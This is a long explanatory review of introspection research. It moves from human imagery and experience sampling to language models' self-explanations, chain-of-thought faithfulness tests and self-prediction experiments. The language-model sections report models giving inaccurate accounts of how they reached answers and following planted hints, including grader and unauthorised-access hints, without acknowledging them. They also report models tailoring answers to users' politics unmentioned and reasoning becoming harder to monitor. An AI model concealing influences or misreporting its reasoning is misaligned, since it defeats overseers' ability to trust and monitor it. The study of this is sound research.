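"Imagery they do not notice" could mean activity in the visual cortex that carries information about a pattern but produces no experience, or it could mean a faint experience that the person overlooks. Only the second would count against introspection, because in the first case someone who says "I see nothing" is right. Decoding cannot tell the two apart, since in both cases the program finds a pattern of activity and the person reports nothing. The rivalry and pupil results suggest that any overlooked experience would have to be weak.

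Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, considers both possibilities. He also considers whether people with aphantasia describe ordinary imagery in an unusual way, or have no imagery and use other strategies. He finds none of the four explanations satisfying and thinks they share a mistaken assumption about how imagery varies between people. Treating imagery as one ability may well be a mistake. Keogh and Pearson's participants reported almost no images of how things look, but rated their sense of where things are in space as highly as other people rated theirs. In another experiment, people with aphantasia who drew a room from memory left out objects and colours, but put the objects they did draw in the right places.

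### Sampling at random moments

In these experiments people tried to have an image and then said what it was like. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, wanted to know what people experience when nobody has asked them to do anything. Since the 1970s he has developed a method that he calls descriptive experience sampling. It works as follows:

1. A participant carries a beeper with an earphone during an ordinary day. It sounds at random, on average about every half hour.
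2. When she hears it, she tries to catch whatever she was experiencing in the last undisturbed moment before the beep, and writes it down at once.
3. She stops for the day after about six beeps.
4. Within 24 hours, Hurlburt or a colleague spends about an hour going through the samples with her. The interviewer keeps returning to what, if anything, was in her experience at that moment, and tries not to suggest an answer.
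5. They repeat the whole procedure on several more days.

Hurlburt expects the first day's descriptions to be poor and often discards them. People tend to explain why they were thinking about something, or say what they usually do. In the interview they learn which details they failed to note, so they know what to look for the next day. The written notes also reduce the delay that makes memory unreliable in Ericsson and Simon's model, though the interview still comes hours later.

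In a 2008 study, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten samples from each of 30 students. Images occurred in about a third of the samples and inner speech in about a quarter, though some students had no inner speech in any of their samples and one had it in three quarters of them. Hurlburt often meets people who are sure that they think in words all the time and then find hardly any words in their samples. In three studies published in 2022, he and his colleagues found that questionnaires about inner speech, images and other common kinds of experience gave frequencies two to four times as high as sampling did.

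Questionnaires and samples are both self-reports, so their disagreement does not prove which is right. The samples seem more trustworthy, because a person who fills in a questionnaire has to estimate from memory how often something happens. If she tries to check by asking herself whether she is talking silently, she will probably find that she is, because she has just asked herself a question. People who looked at the stapler to find out whether it was clear made a similar mistake. But the interviews might make people too strict, so that they stop mentioning inner speech unless they are certain they heard or spoke particular words.

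Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested the method in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). They gave a beeper to a young woman they call Melanie, interviewed her about her samples, and argued about how much to believe. Schwitzgebel worried that Melanie's descriptions came partly from what she already believed about minds. When she reported a richly detailed image, she might have filled in the details during the interview, as people do when they remember a scene. He also thought even a careful interviewer could reveal his expectations. Hurlburt agreed that people's general claims about themselves are untrustworthy, but he thought patient questioning about a single moment, chosen by a random beep, removes most sources of error.

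The two men did not resolve their disagreement. Schwitzgebel was more willing to accept the gist of a sample than its details, which seems about right. Melanie would probably have noticed whether she was thinking about a shopping list, but nobody could check whether she had pictured it in colour. Her improvement over the days is also hard to interpret. She may have become more observant, or she may have learned which answers satisfied her interviewers, as critics suspected of the observers in the dispute over imageless thought.

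### Replies to the sceptic

Schwitzgebel relies heavily on disagreement about experience. In 2002 a group of philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond images and feelings, as psychologists at Würzburg and Cornell had done a century before. At the end, seventeen said it does and eight said it does not. Schwitzgebel thinks at least one side must be badly mistaken about something that was going on in their minds all week.

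Jakob Hohwy proposed another explanation in 2011. Experience itself may vary, between people and within the same person over time, and introspection may mostly report it correctly. He drew on theories in which the brain continually predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Someone who sits still and attends to her own experience has less outside information to keep those predictions steady, so her experience may change.

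Aphantasia supports the idea that people differ. Differences between people don't explain as easily why people change their minds within minutes about how much of a book cover looks clear. If they were right both times, their experience changed completely without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel points out that this would also be a large failure of self-knowledge. Hohwy's view also implies that introspection tells us little about what experience is like when nobody is introspecting.

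In a more limited reply, Peels examined five empirical arguments for scepticism, including the one about imagery questionnaires, and argued that the experiments either did not test introspection or did not show it to be unreliable. One argument starts from the finding that people who can locate a wall by its echoes may not realise they can. Peels is right that not knowing about an ability is different from misdescribing an experience. But this reply does not address the book cover example, where people described their current experience and then took the description back.

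In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Declan Smithies accepts for the sake of argument that people often misjudge their own experience, but denies that this makes introspection no better than perception. Like Burge, he thinks that introspection is immune to brute errors, which are reasonable but false beliefs like those of someone who dreams of a fire. Someone with Anton's syndrome, who is blind but believes that she can see, has no visual experience to support her belief. Smithies thinks that errors of introspection are always of this second kind, because on his view an experience is itself the evidence that one is having it. The spy who mistakes an ice cube for a hot iron, for instance, had evidence of cold and failed to use it. This view may preserve something of Descartes's idea that we stand in a special relation to our own experience, but it gives a psychologist little help in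 deciding whether to believe the spy.

Uriah Kriegel, in *Introspection, Seriously*, defends only the weaker claim that someone who reports an experience is more likely to be having it than someone who denies it. He compares introspection to his sense of smell, which often misses things but is still worth using because coffee is more likely to be nearby when he smells it than when he does not. It is unclear how anyone could know this about introspection if it is our only access to experience. Mckilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, notes that many people think introspective errors are hard or even impossible to detect. The rivalry and pupil experiments help somewhat, because they give researchers a second sign of imagery to compare with the reports. Nothing similar exists yet for most of the experiences that Schwitzgebel discusses.

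### Cautious reports and poor introspection

Two people might have equally faint images, yet one might report an image and the other none. Morales explains such cases with signal detection theory, which engineers developed to evaluate radar and psychologists later applied to perception. In this theory, a person looking for something faint has to decide whether she has picked up a signal or only noise. She reports a signal if the evidence is stronger than some threshold, called her criterion. So her answers depend both on how well she can tell signal from noise and on how much evidence she requires.

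To separate the two, an experimenter has to know when the signal was there. Suppose that three people each look at a screen 200 times, and a faint pattern appears on 100 of those occasions. The hit rate is how often a person says yes when the pattern is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says yes when it is not. Psychologists calculate her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c, as follows:

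d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the pattern from a blank screen. A positive c means she is cautious about saying yes, and a negative c means she says it readily.

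| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Times she said yes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 50% | 134 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Beth | 50% | 16% | 66 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 36% | 30% | 66 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

For Beth, d′ is 0 − (−0.99), or 0.99, and c is −½ × (0 − 0.99), or about 0.50. She can tell the pattern from a blank screen as well as Ana can, but she reports it half as often because she wants more evidence before she says yes. Carla says yes exactly as often as Beth but can hardly see the pattern. Someone who knew only how many times each of them had said yes could not tell which of the two was cautious and which could hardly see the pattern.

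Morales thinks introspection works similarly. A conscious experience produces an internal response, which is usually stronger when the experience is more intense, and the person compares this response with her criterion. She will almost never miss a severe toothache. After painkillers, the ache may be so mild that she sincerely says it has gone. If she knows from earlier visits to the dentist that painkillers take hours to remove such an ache completely, she may require less evidence and report the same mild pain correctly. A frightened patient may cry out even though an anaesthetic has made pain impossible, either because the drill's vibration produced an unusually strong response or because fear has made her ready to call almost anything pain.

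Morales also cites evidence that people's ability to monitor themselves can fail while their perception stays intact. Patients with damage to the front of the brain performed a visual task normally but were about half as good as other people at judging whether their answers were right. He admits that judging one's answers is not quite the same as introspecting an experience, but he thinks the difference matters little in practice.

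The model explains why philosophers who start from severe pains trust introspection more than those who start from faint images. It works less well for Schwitzgebel's first example. A person looking at her desk in good light has an intense visual experience, so the model predicts that she will introspect it accurately, yet people disagree about how much of it is clear. Morales can say that those who report a wide clear area are right, but then the people who changed their minds after the exercise with the book were wrong about an equally intense experience.

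Researchers also cannot calculate d′ for introspection as they can for a pattern on a screen, because they cannot decide in advance when a person will have a faint image and when she will have none. Morales uses the theory mainly as a way of thinking about introspection, not as a set of equations to apply. Even used this way, it gives a reason to be cautious about Hurlburt's results. His participants may report less inner speech after several interviews because they have become stricter about what to count. The theory can also be used to test whether people with aphantasia have ordinary images and are only cautious about reporting them. If so, the images should still have affected what they saw in the rivalry experiment, but Keogh and Pearson found no sign that they did.

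## Do language models explain their answers accurately?

Psychologists checking what people said about their own minds had to rely on indirect signs, such as how long an answer took or whether a pupil widened. Language models are easier to check in one respect, because researchers can record every number a model computes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They asked it for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found the model had used a different one.

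### How the researchers traced the addition

A model's activations are hard to interpret because each of its neurons takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a second model that roughly reproduces the first using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. For any question, they could then draw a diagram showing which features affected which others and, through them, the answer.

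The diagram for 36 + 59 had two paths. One used rough sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

Because the diagram describes the second model, it might be wrong about the original. To test such diagrams, the researchers change features in the original model and see whether its output changes as predicted. They found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model had to supply the year of a journal's 36th volume, counting from 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model add. But the researchers say that their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions they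 try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

The model's explanation was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the two paths corresponds to carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people do something similar when they explain their choices with theories they have picked up from their culture. The same explanation would probably have been accurate if it had come from one of the people whose writing the model learned from.

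### Explanations after an answer and reasoning before it

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already answered 95 when it explained itself, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought can help, because the model writes it before the answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next, so it can write down the result of one step and use it in a later one, as a person does when working out long division on paper.

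But a model can also write its reasoning before its answer without relying on it. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for an intermediate step, taking the square root of 64, that matched its written reasoning. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

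Tracing features this way takes hours of work, even for a question of a few dozen words. Most researchers who study faithfulness, meaning how accurately a model's stated reasoning describes what determined its answer, use a quicker test. They change one thing in the question and see whether the answer changes, much as the experimenters did with the job applicant's file.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing material to questions, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning did not mention it.

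In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The test works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in these cases.

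Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and took their questions from two standard collections, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

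Suppose that a model answers 200 questions with four options each. When researchers add hints, it switches to the hinted option on 60 of them, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 24 of those 60:

faithfulness rate = acknowledged switches / all switches to the hinted option = 24 / 60 = 40%

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the 60 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Suppose the model also switched on 10 other questions to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. If it switches at random, that is about 5 switches per option, so about 5 of the 60 switches to the hinted option were probably random too. Removing those leaves about 55 that the hint caused, and the rate rises to 24 / 55, or about 44%. Chen and colleagues made a correction of this type. It assumes that random switches are spread evenly across the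 options, which may be wrong if a model is more likely to switch to the right answer.

### What newer models do

Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models, most of them much newer than DeepSeek-R1. All were open-weight, meaning people can download and run them. He used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

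The rates also depended on the type of hint and on how Young decided what counted as an acknowledgement. His main method was to ask another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. His second method searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", and passed it to a panel of three other models only if none were found. He left out a sixth type of hint, which changed the order of the options, because it rarely affected the answer.

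| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
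| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models acknowledged the professor almost every time when measured by the second method, but only about half the time by the first, presumably because they often mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints about the grader but only 24.2% of those about the professor, so one overall figure for a model can be misleading.

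Higher scores in Young's test are weak evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% there, compared with 39% in the earlier test. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. Comparisons within his study are safer. The newer DeepSeek model did better than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did better than the older QwQ-32B, which is some evidence of progress, but from only two pairs of models.

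Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer shown to the user separately for words indicating that the model had mentioned the hint. On average, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their chains of thought and 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since he had asked the models only to choose an option, not to list what had influenced them. But someone who read only the final answers usually wouldn't have known there was a hint.

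### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests treat an incomplete account as a false one. A person explaining why she rented a flat may leave out the estate agent's recommendation, although it influenced her, and still correctly describe how she compared the rooms. The objection draws on a comparison between the hint test and two other measures of faithfulness. One replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler, and the other makes the model forget a step of the reasoning. Each then checks whether the answer changes. Their results differ from the hint test's on which chains of thought are unfaithful.

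The tests can disagree because they measure different things. The hint test measures whether the text names a particular influence, and the others measure whether the model relied on the text. A model could rely on every line it wrote and still leave out the hint that led it to write those lines. So a low score on the hint test is a good reason to doubt that a chain of thought is complete, but it is weak evidence that the model made it up.

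Planted hints may also be unlike anything models normally encounter, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, found problems without planting any. When they asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, the models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must have been wrong, and since the models leaned systematically towards one answer, the arguments probably did not determine the answer.

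Young's rates may also overstate how often models acknowledge helpful hints. He cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Models may mention harmful hints more often because those hints conflict with their own reasoning. Helpful hints are harder to study, though, because a model that reaches the right answer may not have used the hint.

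### When a model needs to write things down

The hints in these tests, such as "the answer is B", are simple enough that a model can use them without writing anything about them. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps, some of the computation has to go through the text, where a reader may be able to find it.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers used maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and asked for a number instead of offering options, so that guessing was unlikely to succeed. They then added clues to the answer. Some were as simple as Chen's, but others needed working out. One was an email giving the answer as 4 more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. The researchers first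 tested whether each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning, and classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model almost never could.

They judged the results by two standards. Under the strict standard, a model had to acknowledge that it had used a clue. Under the relaxed one, it could instead show all the main steps from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. This meets only the relaxed standard, because the model shows the calculation but gives a false source for it.

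The researchers examined 21,272 chains of thought in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen 3 235B had used a clue that required written reasoning. Only three were plausibly unfaithful, even in the relaxed sense. The researchers also showed the chains of thought, without the clues, to OpenAI's o3 and asked it whether the author had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 had a hit rate of 99.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. It did almost as well when the clues were simple.

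These results strongly support the argument from necessity, though the conditions were favourable. The models normally ignored many of the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues reliably, which could also have made them mention the clues more often. The detector's task may also have been easier than it sounds, because the clue users were working on problems they could not solve and the others on problems they could. A chain of thought that reaches the right answer to a hard problem without a real solution is already suspicious.

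Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Dhoot replicated a study by Emmons and colleagues, extending it from Google's Gemini models to eleven models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but when a hint required computation, they did this barely more often than chance would explain.

The argument covers only tasks that a model cannot do without writing, and there may be fewer of these as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also reported that this model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. METR's clues might therefore have to be much harder to have the same effect on a model released in 2026. Researchers can check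 whether a model needs to write to do a given task by asking it to answer without writing anything first.

### What necessary reasoning can leave out

A model that has to write down its reasoning may still leave out what led it to reason that way. In METR's results, models often worked through a difficult clue without acknowledging that it was a clue, so by the strict standard they were not reliably faithful even on these clues.

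A chain of thought also involves many small choices, such as which consideration to raise first or when to stop checking. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how information that a model never mentions can nudge these choices, while each step still looks sensible. Someone choosing between two flats might need to write down their features because she cannot keep them all in mind. If she knows that her sister likes the second flat, she may judge its kitchen and noise a little more generously. Every entry on her list is defensible, but the list does not mention her sister's preference.

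Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested fifteen open-weight models for similar omissions. In one scenario, a model advises on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees and receives information about the user's politics. The researchers put this information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the user's views. Among the answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the model wrote in its chain of thought that it would tailor the answer to that preference.

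All fifteen models stated this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this gap.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no decision to report. If information from a tool influences answers less, more of the matches would be coincidences, and the models would look less faithful than they were. Questions of opinion don't force a model to write down steps, so these results don't contradict METR's. But they suggest that tests with a hint in the user's message overestimate how much a model will disclose when it finds the same information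 itself.

### What the text is evidence for

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of the 42 medical papers it examined, and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems, treated a chain of thought as a way of interpreting a model. A doctor may have good reason to read a model's argument for a diagnosis, since she can judge whether it supports the diagnosis. But she should not infer that the model reached the diagnosis for those reasons, especially if it wrote them afterwards. For example, carrying the 1 is a correct way to show that 36 and 59 make 95, but Claude did not use it to get the answer.

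If a chain of thought mentions a hint and builds on it, the hint probably influenced the answer. The lack of a mention is weaker evidence that the hint had no influence. In the worked example, a hint changed 60 of 200 answers, so before reading a chain of thought we would estimate a 30% chance that the hint changed that answer. The model didn't mention the hint in 36 of those 60 cases. If it also didn't mention it in the other 140, then the hint changed 36 of the 176 answers given without mentioning it, or about 20%. Finding no mention of the hint should therefore lower our estimate only from 30% to about 20%.

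Written steps are better evidence when the model could not have reached the answer without them. In those cases, the steps can show that the model carried out a particular calculation. METR's results suggest that a reader can often use them to tell what the model was doing, regardless of the stated reasons.

None of this requires introspection. A model that solves the donkey riddle in writing is calculating on the page, much as a person does when she thinks aloud, and it need not judge its own states. Even "I chose B because the professor said so" could be something the model infers from its answer, B, and the professor's opinion in the prompt. Anyone else who had read both could have made the same inference.

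## Does a language model know itself better than an observer does?

Researchers test whether a model uses information that an outsider lacks when it describes itself. They give an observer the same evidence and compare the observer's description with the model's, as Nisbett and Bellows did for people with the job applicant's file. For language models, the observer is usually another language model.

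### Measuring the advantage

Call the two models A and B. Both learn from the same examples of A's behaviour, and then both predict how A will answer new questions. A's advantage is the difference between their scores:

advantage = A's accuracy about A − B's accuracy about A

Suppose that model A correctly predicts 80% of its own answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If A answers yes to 70% of them, always guessing yes would score 70%, so A's score is weak evidence of self-knowledge. If model B scores 78% when predicting A's answers, A's advantage is only 2 percentage points. B can do this well because developers train most models on similar text. Both models will say that the capital of France is Paris, for example, so B can predict that answer without having learned anything about A.

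A large advantage can also mislead. A may simply be better at prediction than B, which researchers can check by having both models predict B as well. Similarity is harder to account for. Suppose that when predicting A, A scores 60% and B scores 45%, but a third model, with the same design and training text as A but different random starting settings, also scores 60%. The third model has no access to A's activations, so A's 15-point lead over B is no evidence that A used them. In the same way, the sister of the woman with the missing keys might guess where she left them better than a stranger could, because they grew up in the same house.

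### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison using fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Their experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Ask a model many questions and record a property of each answer, such as its second letter or whether a number is odd or even.
2. Fine-tune the model to name that property when asked what it would have answered.
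3. Fine-tune a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first.
4. Test both on kinds of question that neither saw during fine-tuning, without letting them write out any reasoning.

The researchers asked for a property because a model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked" and simply answering the question. They used about 30,000 examples from six sets of questions and tested the models on six other sets. Before this training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Afterwards, each was better at predicting itself than the other was at predicting it:

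| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama's advantage in predicting itself was 16.7 points, GPT-4o's was 12.8, and that of GPT-3.5, an older model, was only 0.8. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Llama, so ability alone cannot explain why Llama beat it at predicting Llama. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because in a separate check GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

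Binder and colleagues also found that the models had learned more than their training examples contained. The examples included only the most likely answers, but the models were also tested on estimating probabilities. For instance, a model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second letter. In one such test, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

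In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it answered other questions, but nobody trained it to predict the changes. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have fitted the old behaviour better.

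The models failed at harder tasks. They could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review would be favourable, any better than by guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour in such tests with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve the models on other tests of self-knowledge.

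Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulating itself. Asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" internally and pick out the "u". This would explain the failures with stories and reviews, since a model cannot compute a whole story before writing its first word. As in Gareth Evans's account of how people know their beliefs, a model asked what it would say may just start working out the answer. Singh and colleagues accept that an observer who sees only the question cannot do this, but they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense because the model need not represent any of its own states to do it.

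### Do models know their own grammar?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models without any fine-tuning. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right and treat the answer as evidence of rules that those people follow without being able to state them. With a language model there is another way to find out. It assigns a probability to every sentence, and researchers can calculate whether it gives a higher probability to "The cats sleep" than to "The cats sleeps". They can then ask the model which sentence is better English and compare the two results:

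direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence or reply, and log is the natural logarithm. If the first sentence is ten times as likely as the second, the direct preference is about 2.3, and if the two are equally likely, it is 0. The researchers also asked each question with the sentences in reverse order and averaged the results, in case a model tended to choose whichever came first.

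If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match the preferences measured directly from those probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's. Song and colleagues tested this on 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting settings, using 294 pairs of sentences on which at least some models disagreed. The correlations between stated and direct preferences were low, never more than 0.25 even within a single model. They tended to be higher when two models were more alike, but a model matched itself no better than its similarity to other models would predict. The researchers found the same result when they asked which of two words was more likely to come next, in texts ranging from Wikipedia articles to random strings of words.

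The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, so they had not simply misunderstood the question. They probably answered from what they had learned about English, including what people have written about grammar, without using the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's models may have done better because they were fine-tuned, or because the study did not control for similarity between models. The first explanation fits both studies, since Binder's models also did poorly before training. Similarity may account for part of the advantage in the table, but it does not easily explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour. Training a model nearly identical to Llama to predict Llama's behaviour would be a good check. If that model did as well as Llama itself, much of the evidence for privileged access would disappear.

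### Can a model tell its own temperature?

When a language model writes, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a program picks one at random according to them. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely words. If two words have chances of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the chances become about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at 2. Users or developers choose the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it.

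Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged its temperature low because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged its temperature high.

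Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the style. In an earlier test, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan don't count that report as introspection because they think Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work.

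In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too permissive. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he has not introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses no more computation. Gemini's report does not count because anyone can read its sentence about elephants and guess the model's temperature setting. A report would count if the model could detect a setting that an outsider could find only by analyzing its activations with much more computation.

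They also tested how reliable such reports are by asking four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting was. Other models that read the same sentences judged the temperature as well as the models that had written them, but none did better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites these results as evidence that the reports depend on cues anyone could use.

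Comșa and Shanahan gave examples without claiming how often such reports are right, and Song and colleagues could not test the Gemini models used in that work because they were no longer available. But if most reports follow the requested style, a correct report is weak evidence that the temperature caused it, so many correct reports might fail even the permissive definition.

Oddly, under the stricter definition, a model could stop introspecting without changing at all, if someone invented a way of analysing activations that took less computation. Song and colleagues accept that their definition does not fit every intuition, because they want to identify self-reports that would save researchers from studying a model from outside. But it is unclear how to apply the definition to Binder's experiment, which they cite as evidence of privileged self-access. Anyone who can run Llama can find the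 second letter of its answer by asking it the original question, which takes about as much computation as asking it to predict the letter and gives the right answer more often.

### Can a model report preferences it has just learned?

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) tested reports closer to the explanations people give of their choices. The models reported how much weight they gave each attribute of an option, which psychologists had estimated for people choosing homes. The researchers gave the models random preferences because a correct report of an ordinary preference would prove little. A model trained on human writing would know, for example, that most people prefer a larger flat.

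As Singh and colleagues describe the design, the researchers invented 100 people, each of whom had to choose between options of one kind, such as flats, refrigerators or holidays. Each kind of option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. One person might strongly prefer small flats and hardly care about anything else. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 example choices that followed these weights, without showing them the weights.

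The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights. The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute mattered, using separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices. Their reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were actually using. When the original models, without this training, guessed the same weights, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models had clearly learned something about their new preferences, although a correlation of 0.54 means that their reports accounted for less than a third of the variation in the weights.

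Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of accurate self-reports. For kinds of choices that were not in these examples, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. So the models had learned more than a list of correct answers. The training might have made them better at detecting what influenced their choices, or only better at expressing what they already knew as numbers.

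The researchers acknowledge that training a model to choose small flats may also have stored something like "I prefer small flats" in its settings. The model could later recall this without observing anything about how it chooses. The same doubt arose about the people who reported their weights after choosing between homes. Plunkett's experiment tested lasting preferences, so it cannot show whether a model can observe the process that leads to a particular choice.

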